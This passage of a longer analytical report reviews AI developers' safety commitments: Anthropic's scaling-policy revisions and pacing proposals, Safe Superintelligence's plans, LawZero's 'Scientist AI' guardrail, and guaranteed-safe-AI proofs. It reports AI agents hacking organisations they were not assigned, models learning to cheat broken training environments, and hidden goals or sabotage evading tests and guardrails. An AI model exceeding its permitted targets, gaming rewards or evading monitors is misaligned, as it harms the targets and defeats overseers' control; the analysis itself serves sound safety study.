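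Anthropic concluded in 2023 that it should always act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. In November 2026, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a clearer promise to stop than anything in the 2023 document, but it reverses the burden of proof, since Amodei would now have to be convinced of the danger, where Anthropic once needed evidence to rule it out. The Effective Altruism Forum critic counts the 2023 statement among the commitments Anthropic has walked back. That goes a little too far, since a company can allow for a bad scenario and still build, but Amodei's later wording is less cautious.

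thezvi doubts that Amodei's promise would work even if he means it. Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he would notice if it could not.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

In the 2023 document, Anthropic said it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models and safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Policy followed six months later.

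Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as spreading copies of itself without human help or enabling a novice to make a biological weapon. The results determined the model's AI Safety Level (ASL), on a scale that Anthropic based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic had to hold back a model if it lacked the safeguards for that model's level, and it pledged to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up.

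Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, uses biological weapons to illustrate the difference between ASL-2 and ASL-3 models. An ASL-2 model may offer instructions, but they are unreliable or no more detailed than the results of an internet search. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge, so Anthropic must protect its code better and block dangerous answers. If it cannot do so immediately, it must find a temporary solution, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release.

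Anthropic had to apply the policy under pressure in February 2025. Its safety staff told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might be capable enough to help make biological weapons. Competitors were releasing their own models, and Amodei was finishing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed, a decision he called painful. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei accepted a delay without knowing how long it would last, but the tests came out in the company's favour before it had to give up much.

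In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Obsolete pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The purpose was to define the next level of danger before building anything close to it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy did not include the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised.

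Anthropic wrote the policy, ran the tests and could revise the requirements as a model approached them. Changing the policy after two years was not bad in itself, since Anthropic had learned a great deal about its models by then. But its public version history did not highlight that this promise had been removed, and readers could find the removal only in a marked-up copy linked from the page.

### What version 3.0 changed

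Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Under the original policy, a pause depended on what a model could do and whether the safeguards were adequate. The new version also takes Anthropic's position in the race into account. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's 2023 pledge committed it to pause development of a model if it could not make its safeguards strong enough, whatever its rivals were doing. Version 3.0 commits it to pause in that situation if it is far ahead, but lets it continue if a rival is close behind. Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so version 3.0's promise to pause would almost never apply unless a few months counts as a significant lead.

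Anthropic also replaced its original promise to define each safety level before reaching it with a system based on published documents. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports assess the danger from Anthropic's models. These documents give outsiders more to criticise, but publishing a worrying report does not in itself stop a training run.

Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A unilateral stop might achieve little if a less careful company took the lead a month later, and Carlsmith's case for working at Anthropic depends on the same argument. But Anthropic expected competition when it was founded, and the 2023 pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure. The policy expert Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give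 enough assurance about the risks.

Calvin also criticised the "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote alongside its own policy, saying that it is weaker and contains no binding rules about how Anthropic uses models internally. thezvi connects the framework to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and takes it as a sign that a company may prepare one document for the law and another that it really follows. The lack of binding rules on internal use is a serious omission, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

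### The July disclosures

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests of its cyber abilities. Staff found the hacks by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic blamed the way the tests had been set up and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. In September, Amodei wrote that the incidents had come partly from broken training environments that Anthropic had failed to filter out. A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises and earns rewards. If the task is broken, the model may earn the reward by cheating and learn to cheat elsewhere. That habit may persist wherever people use the model, which makes it a more serious problem than a badly configured test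 that can be fixed quickly.

At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Pausing the environments makes sense if training was part of the problem. Both measures covered only the activities that had caused concern, and Anthropic itself decided how long they would last. It continued to release models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

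### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic had started to discuss a wider slowdown in June. Its *When AI builds itself* warned that people might lose control of AI systems that can fully build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The company planned to spend the following months working out with governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw this as a business strategy to attract regulators to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing towards it.

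In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, attacking targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

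He had not supported a pause in 2023, because he did not see what researchers would have done with the time. Studying the alignment of those early models would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 were capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it and check whether it kept its commitments, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic promised to do this even if other companies did not. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from these but not conclusions it disliked. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards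 and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help make such agreements legal. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. One possibility was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considered to be at the very edge of what was possible.

Infobae noted that the only step Anthropic would take alone was to let others observe it. The essay largely matched the views of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company over the danger, but any slowdown depended on other people.

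In October, Anthropic agreed to let the nonprofit METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders could not have produced this finding without this access. thezvi praised the commitment but thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had provided the full employee-like access they promised, because they also had trade secrets to protect.

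### The proposals of November

Amodei published the second part on 30 November. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, the benefits are great, and he thinks it can be developed safely. But he proposed five principles for American legislation.

Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and audit the companies. Companies would have to give evaluators access similar to that of employees. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law would also stop developers from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless their safety measures had improved to match. This last condition closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic is no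 longer willing to accept it alone, and Amodei wants the law to impose it on all developers.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a frontier model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait, which a qualified agency could extend, would give people time to study each model before it helped build its successor. He compared the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Amodei thought no company should attempt full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that current AI could not yet build its successor alone but might be able to soon.

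Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Le Pogam also expected the leading laboratories to write the rules and use them to shut out newcomers.

That suspicion had some support. In September, journalists obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to several congressional offices. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi published a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that any override should be narrow,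 that the company would revise the wording, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. thezvi strongly agreed on these points.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

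Amodei also announced steps Anthropic was already taking. The six-week delay moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January so that Anthropic could make the model's weights harder to steal and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the delay had allowed Anthropic to move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei said he would extend the pretraining delay if he was not satisfied by January.

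This goes further than the September essay, because Anthropic was now slowing part of its own work without waiting for anyone else. Six weeks is also a significant delay if rivals are only a few months apart, but METR's estimate makes it look small. Even if Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks of the year, rather than just one training run, and worked at twice its previous speed for the other 46, it would still have made 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate.

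Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asked how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened. Nobody had seen the original date, nobody outside would see the new run begin, and only Anthropic would decide when the work was good enough. But the blog also mentions some evidence for the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

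Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short this was. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei suggesting that it slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have been a more accurate figure for Amodei's suggestion, whereas he thinks the driver has to stop.

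He imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, whereas the waits Amodei proposes for the law would total 12 to 18 months. Both figures overstate the delay, because research continues with the previous model during each wait. If the previous model supports research at half the speed of the new one, a 14-day wait delays progress by only seven days.

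The rule may be more useful as a chance to examine a model before staff rely on it for the next one. For that, Anthropic would have to be willing to wait longer when it finds a problem, and be honest about which research is for safety and which is for capabilities. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides for itself which research counts as which, and in practice the same work often serves both purposes. For example, Anthropic argued in 2023 that methods for making models more honest and helpful are safety research, even though they also make the models worth more.

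### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

In October, Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things that seemed to contradict its mission. thezvi reproduced the list and much of Amodei's answer.

Anthropic had started a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, spent heavily on speeding up AI research and reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called this growth ordinary business and said it predated his call for pacing. That is a fair defence against a charge of hypocrisy, but a company that considers the automation of its own research the main reason to slow down cannot also treat it as ordinary business.

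Amodei defended two further items, version 3 of the scaling policy and the compliance framework. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better: the letter to Congress, the draft bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". That remark is hard to reconcile with his own footnote that the race to the top also works for a company that isn't in the lead.

Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices that he thought far outweighed Calvin's. Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular. It blocked biological questions so strictly that scientists joked about it and competitors used it as a selling point. It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. Its biggest sacrifice was probably delaying Mythos, a class of model that it had in February 2026 but did not make generally available until June. In the meantime it gave selected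 partners access to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

The Mythos delay is stronger evidence in Anthropic's favor than the six weeks in November, because the model already existed and the company could have sold it. thezvi agreed that the sacrifices were real, though he suspected that circumstances had sometimes forced Anthropic to make them. But these examples mostly concern whom Anthropic serves and when it releases a model, while Calvin's strongest items concern how quickly it builds the next one. A company can be careful about customers and releases while still speeding up development.

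### A lead too short to spend

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's actions that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, then complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a pivotal act. Amodei does not describe his strategy this way and denies that the race to the top is a rush to build safe AI first.

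The essay begins with points in Anthropic's favour. Few other groups have a complete plan for lasting safety, and Anthropic's might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. CA23 finds Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways. Commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and it has probably led competitors to adopt some safety practices they otherwise would not have.

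CA23 nevertheless argues that the plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month when it matters. This is a serious problem by Amodei's own figures, since he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. AI might help researchers do more in that month, but they would need to work at least twelve times as fast to do a year's work. Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and mid-November 2026, so a long lead looks unlikely.

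A supporter of Anthropic can answer that this is why Amodei asks for coordination and legislation. If the leading companies slow down together, none of them needs a lead. That would be a good answer if the companies had agreed to this, but Anthropic is building before it knows whether they will. If coordination fails, the company will have to choose between stopping alone, which Amodei rejects, and continuing with much less time than he thinks researchers need.

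In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), was unsure whether expecting to be safer than others can justify building a technology that threatens everyone. But he argued that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By this standard, Amodei's two essays count in his favour and the leaked bill counts against him. Soares also complained that Amodei had changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans.

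thezvi's main objection would remain even if every competitor copied Anthropic. He calls its standard of safety, the "top" in the race to the top, "woefully inadequate". In his view Amodei assumes that good safeguards and moderate caution can make the risk very small, which may be roughly true of current models but not of superintelligence. Anthropic then draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence and a race to a standard that will not protect anyone from it. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. An answer would show whether Amodei builds because he thinks a pause is impossible or because he would not want one.

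### The share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. According to *Anthropic*, The Week's round-up of press comment, the company is worth $1 trillion and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires.

The money buys computing power, which Anthropic can use for safety research or to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. Jasmine Sun of The New York Times expected Anthropic to use it for self-improvement. The sale also gives many people a reason to dislike bad news. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a 10% fall in the share price costs investors $100 billion, and many of the employees who would have to report that a model is unsafe have much of their wealth in the company. Even if they are honest, they may find the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous test more convincing.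 Parmy Olson of Bloomberg compared Anthropic to Facebook, whose founder kept talking about its mission after the company went public while adding harmful features to keep people scrolling.

So far, caution has not hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the end of that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. Investors may also have decided that six weeks was too short to matter.

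Being a public company makes some of Anthropic's statements easier to trust, since it can face legal consequences for misleading investors. Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, which should make it harder for shareholders to complain if that happens. But Anthropic decided before the share sale to delay pretraining. If it is not satisfied with its safeguards in January, it will have to extend the delay as a listed company.

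## Safe Superintelligence and LawZero: laboratories founded to build only a safe system

Anthropic sells increasingly capable models and tries to make each one safe enough to release. Two scientists instead founded laboratories intended to build only a safe system. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving his job as OpenAI's chief scientist. He wants to build a superintelligence that cares about other beings. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist, launched the nonprofit LawZero a year later and wants to build a system that has no goals of its own.

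### One product

Safe Superintelligence introduced itself as "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab, with one goal and one product". It planned to build a safe superintelligence without first selling weaker models, to avoid pressure from product schedules. It intended to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

Taken seriously, this is a conditional commitment, because capabilities would have to wait whenever safety fell behind. But SSI did not explain how to compare safety with capabilities. Developers have hundreds of tests of what a model can do but no accepted scale for how safe it is, so it is unclear what being "ahead" would mean. SSI has not published a test that its system must pass or named anyone outside the company who would judge the result. In August 2026, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported that the company had published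 no research in its first two years, and that its website had long offered little beyond a short mission statement and a way to apply for a job. Yudkowsky's plan for a Friendly AI also involved some secrecy, but he at least described what he would want to verify before launching it.

### Sutskever's change of view

In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He still liked staying out of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said superintelligence might take a long time, and he had come to think it valuable for the world to see powerful AI, because seeing an AI do something is much more convincing than reading an essay that predicts it. He now put more weight on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and said this might change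 the company's plans. He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the only question was what to release first.

Another reason Patel gave for gradual release was that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He could not think of an engineering discipline that had made its products safe mainly by thinking about safety. His argument is strong for failures that people notice and survive, but weaker for a system that might behave well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

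Sutskever predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would start to cooperate on safety, companies would become much more paranoid, and governments and the public would want to act. Much of this happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and called for a slower pace after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. This weakens his reason for SSI to release anything, since people had already seen how powerful AI was from other companies' models.

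He also has an unusual idea of what SSI would release, "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the job. Such a system would keep changing after its makers had tested it. Even if SSI shows that the system is safe when tested, it still has to show that ten years' worth of medical practice, perhaps acquired in a week, has not changed its values.

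### What the system should care about

Sutskever thinks companies should aim for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He suspects this would be easier than building an AI that cares only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, which may be why they feel some empathy for animals. An AI might care about other sentient beings for a similar reason. The argument depends on the AI being sentient and on sentience leading to empathy, but some people are cruel even though they are sentient.

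Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. If there were 10 billion people and 10 trillion sentient AIs, and the system cared equally about each, people would receive about 0.1% of its concern. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider when the time came. He also thought that capping the power of the strongest systems would help a great deal, though he did not know how to do it. A powerful enough system that pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly might produce results people would not like. He suggested that the answer might be to avoid building the usual kind of agent trained by reinforcement learning.

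SSI's research concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. Sutskever thinks current models generalise far worse than people, and that this weakness may also explain much of the difficulty of alignment. Learning human values unreliably and acting on them unreliably are both failures to generalise. If he is right, one discovery could make AI both more capable and easier to align, which would explain why SSI works on the two together. But he admitted that nobody could yet say what much better generalisation would do for alignment. It would certainly make a model more capable, so SSI could build a more dangerous system before it knows how to align it.

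### Nvidia's investment and the rumoured launch

SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. Sutskever said this bought enough computing power to show whether his ideas worked, because his competitors used much of theirs to serve customers. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was thought to spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Reuters put it at $5 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Sutskever said SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

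Nvidia said it had invested after getting rare access to this research, which it described as a new direction towards "powerful and robustly aligned" AI. Nvidia is therefore one of the few outsiders who know what SSI is doing, but it is a poor judge of whether the result is safe because it owns part of the company and supplies its chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) said SSI would probably spend the money on Nvidia processors, and reported that some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. SSI had promised that its business model would protect it from such pressure.

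Sutskever has resisted commercial pressure at least once. Meta offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and he refused. His co-founder Daniel Gross, then the chief executive, left for Meta. The refusal suggests that Sutskever cares about keeping control of the project, though we learn little from it about when he would consider a system safe.

In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would release its first model that month. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, then said he had access to the most important new model of the year. He did not name it, but others guessed it came from SSI. According to Globes, experts believed the model could update its own weights while reading a document, so that what it learned would persist after a conversation ended. Earlier attempts at this had made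 models lose knowledge or safety restraints. The experts thought SSI might have solved that problem, but they were not at all certain that it had built a safer AI.

By early December, news outlets had still not reported a launch. SSI may be holding back a model that does not meet its standard, or it may have no model ready to release. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they have no evidence yet of how SSI applies its condition.

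### Bengio's scientist without goals

Bengio objects to the AI agents that most companies are trying to build, because he thinks a sufficiently capable one might escape human control. He told TIME in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* that a cure for cancer would not be worth it if another version of the same AI went rogue and killed billions of people with biological weapons. He thinks this risk is unnecessary, because an AI could help find the cure without being an agent.

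In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) describe the alternative, "Scientist AI", as a system that has no aims in the world and takes no actions there. Its world model produces theories that would explain what people have observed. A second part uses those theories to answer questions and gives its answers as probabilities.

A Scientist AI would also try to explain why people wrote what they did, whereas today's language models first learn to imitate human writing. If a company's website claims that its new drug is harmless, the drug may be harmless, or the company may want to sell it and have ignored a side effect. The system would weigh both explanations against the other evidence. A thousand websites repeating the claim would not settle the matter if they all had the same reason to make it.

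The paper proposes using such a system for scientific research and for studying how to build safer agents. The system could also act as a guardrail for an agent that someone else built. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit people have set.

### One decision with numbers

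The estimate takes every plausible theory into account, including unlikely ones:

P(harm | action, evidence) = Σ P(theory | evidence) × P(harm | theory, action).

Suppose an AI agent tries to install new control software in a regional power grid, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a serious blackout. The Scientist AI has three theories about the software. The figures are invented.

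| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of a blackout if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software works as described | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It conflicts with some older equipment | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| It contains hidden sabotage | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **1.69%** |

The guardrail blocks the installation. A system that relied only on the theory it rated most probable would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and let the agent go ahead.

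The operators now try the software on an offline copy of the grid, and nothing goes wrong. Working software would always pass this trial, software that conflicts with old equipment would pass 10% of the time, and software built for sabotage would pass half the time, because its author may have designed it to behave normally during tests. After the trial, the probability is about 98.0% that the software works, 0.9% that it conflicts with old equipment and 1.1% that it is sabotage. The risk falls to 0.8%, so the guardrail lets the agent proceed. Most of the remaining risk comes from sabotage, so the operators know to investigate that next.

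A limit of 1% per action is far too high for an agent that acts often. If the agent takes 100 independent actions with a 0.8% risk each, the probability of at least one blackout is 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or 55%. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million actions, the guardrail would have to block anything riskier than about one in a hundred million. Probabilities that small are very difficult to estimate, and leaving out a single theory can make the estimate worthless.

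People also have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. LawZero can supply the risk estimate, but whoever runs the guardrail sets the limit, and a company in a hurry can raise it.

### What LawZero had shown by late 2026

LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. It planned to develop its method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems. In January 2026, Bengio said he had become convinced that people could build AI with no hidden goals. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) recounts that he had been desperate three years earlier. He attributed the change to a line of research rather than a single discovery.

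LawZero published a more formal argument in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, and summarised it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The main risk the paper addresses is "implicit agency", where a system picks up goals nobody asked for, either by imitating people who have goals or by learning to win their approval. LawZero's training method rewards the system only for how well its theories explain the evidence, never for what happens in the world after it answers. LawZero calls the resulting property "consequence invariance".

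Consequence invariance addresses Yudkowsky's example of the tool that gets rid of a patient's disease by predicting his death, because a system with this property would gain nothing by making a prediction come true.

The paper argues mathematically that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to mislead people consistently across many answers. If 20 answers each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, the chance of all 20 being wrong that way would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>. A hidden goal could make all 20 wrong together, so the argument depends on the training never creating one. It also depends on how closely a real training run, with limited data and computing power, would meet the paper's conditions.

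This is much more than SSI has published, and other researchers can check it for mistakes. But it is an argument about a training method, and LawZero does not appear to have shown a Scientist AI that can reliably supervise a frontier agent. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview from after Anthropic's share sale, LawZero was still working towards the trustworthy system.

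### The standard of guaranteed safe AI

Bengio had already helped develop a stricter standard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), proposes that developers provide a quantitative guarantee that a system is safe. They would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then have to produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

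For the power grid, the world model would describe how the equipment responds to commands. The specification might require the chance of a serious blackout to stay below one in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that the control software meets this limit in every situation the model covers. The operators in the example above ran one trial and revised an estimate, but passing a trial shows only that the software worked in that trial.

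The standard would also let a regulator or a rival company confirm the result without trusting the developer, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. They would still have to agree that the world model is accurate and that the specification covers everything important. That may be feasible for a power grid, but for a superintelligence that can act anywhere, somebody would have to define mathematically which changes to the world are acceptable. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem by having the AI work out what humanity wants.

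Conjecture, an alignment startup, has tried to limit AI in a different way. Its design, Cognitive Emulation, is meant to bound what a system can do and make it reason in ways people can understand and control, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* The system would imitate human reasoning, a much looser goal than copying a brain neuron by neuron. If it solved an engineering problem in steps an engineer could follow, people could find the step where it went wrong and would have some idea of what it could not do. But the design would exclude solutions that no human could have reasoned out, which are part of the reason for building superintelligence. It also offers only limited protection against bad motives, since people can reason in understandable ways and still lie.

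### Turning the scientist into an agent

A very good predictor is most of what an agent needs. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which of a thousand possible actions would be most likely to make them rich, take that action, and repeat. A short program could do this automatically. The combined system would then pursue its owner's goals, even though the Scientist AI itself would still have none.

LawZero accepts that people will want systems that act. In its design, separate code that people can audit handles actions such as searching or using tools, and a guardrail withholds answers whose estimated risk is too high. This is a good design for users who keep the guardrail, but a thief, or a government that takes over the project, could remove it. Bengio acknowledges that even a safe method can be misused and wants strong governance alongside it. LawZero has recruited people with experience in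 human rights and democratic institutions to help guide its decisions. They may make LawZero more trustworthy, but they will have no control over copies that others run.

Bengio's proposal is still an improvement on an ordinary agent, because it would remove the danger from the system's own aims and leave only the danger that people misuse it. How much safer this makes the world depends on who obtains the system. A developer that built a working Scientist AI would need security at least as good as Yudkowsky demanded for a task AGI.

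### Guarantees and the world outside the model

A proof of safety covers only the events that the world model includes. Suppose a developer proves that a factory robot will never hit anyone, using a model in which every person is at least a metre tall. The proof does not cover a crawling child. Wei Dai made the same point about encryption schemes.

Even a small chance that the world model is wrong can raise the risk of disaster far above what a proof implies. Suppose a proof puts that risk at one in a million if the model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong, and a 10% chance of disaster in that case, the real risk is about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times the proven figure.

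Developers can reduce this problem by using many theories at once, as the Scientist AI does, and by shutting a system down when its surroundings stop behaving as the model predicted. Shutdown helps only if the discrepancy appears before the harm. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, where people can list most of what might go wrong. It is hardest to apply to a superintelligence, which would be valuable largely because it could find possibilities its makers missed.

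### Whether a safer design can keep up

In the race model described earlier, a team that keeps full precautions wins less often. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps, an agent will complete only 37% of 100-step tasks without an interruption, which customers would notice. A company whose agent has no guardrail can sell a more convenient product. Bengio recognises that most leading laboratories still prefer agents because of the immediate profits.

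Sutskever answers that SSI has a different technical approach and may not need the most computing power to show that it works. He also expects companies to eventually agree on what a first superintelligence should be like, which would make it less important who builds it. But he estimated that an AI that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. If a rival builds one in two years with current methods, SSI's restraint will have made little difference.

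LawZero does not have to reach advanced AI first, because other developers could attach its guardrail to their own agents. But Bengio thinks the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it watches. Someone would therefore have to train a Scientist AI on the scale of the strongest models, and train new versions as the agents improved. Anthropic raised about 2,700 times as much in its share sale as LawZero had at its launch. Unless a government pays, LawZero will probably need money or computers from a company that already sells agents, and that company would have to accept a product that sometimes blocks what its customers want to do.

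Bengio has also asked companies, governments and employees of AI laboratories to stop developing ever more capable systems. A halt would give LawZero time to find out whether its method works on large models. It would also need an exception for LawZero, or for whoever trained the Scientist AI, because a predictor as intelligent as the best agents would be one of the world's most capable AI systems.

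## The Statement on Superintelligence: conditions set for everyone

Bengio has also endorsed a condition that would apply to every developer, including LawZero. In October 2025 he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

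OpenAI and Anthropic mostly judge for themselves whether they have met their own conditions. Under the statement, scientists and the public would decide, but the statement does not specify which scientists or how to ask the public.

### Who signed and who declined

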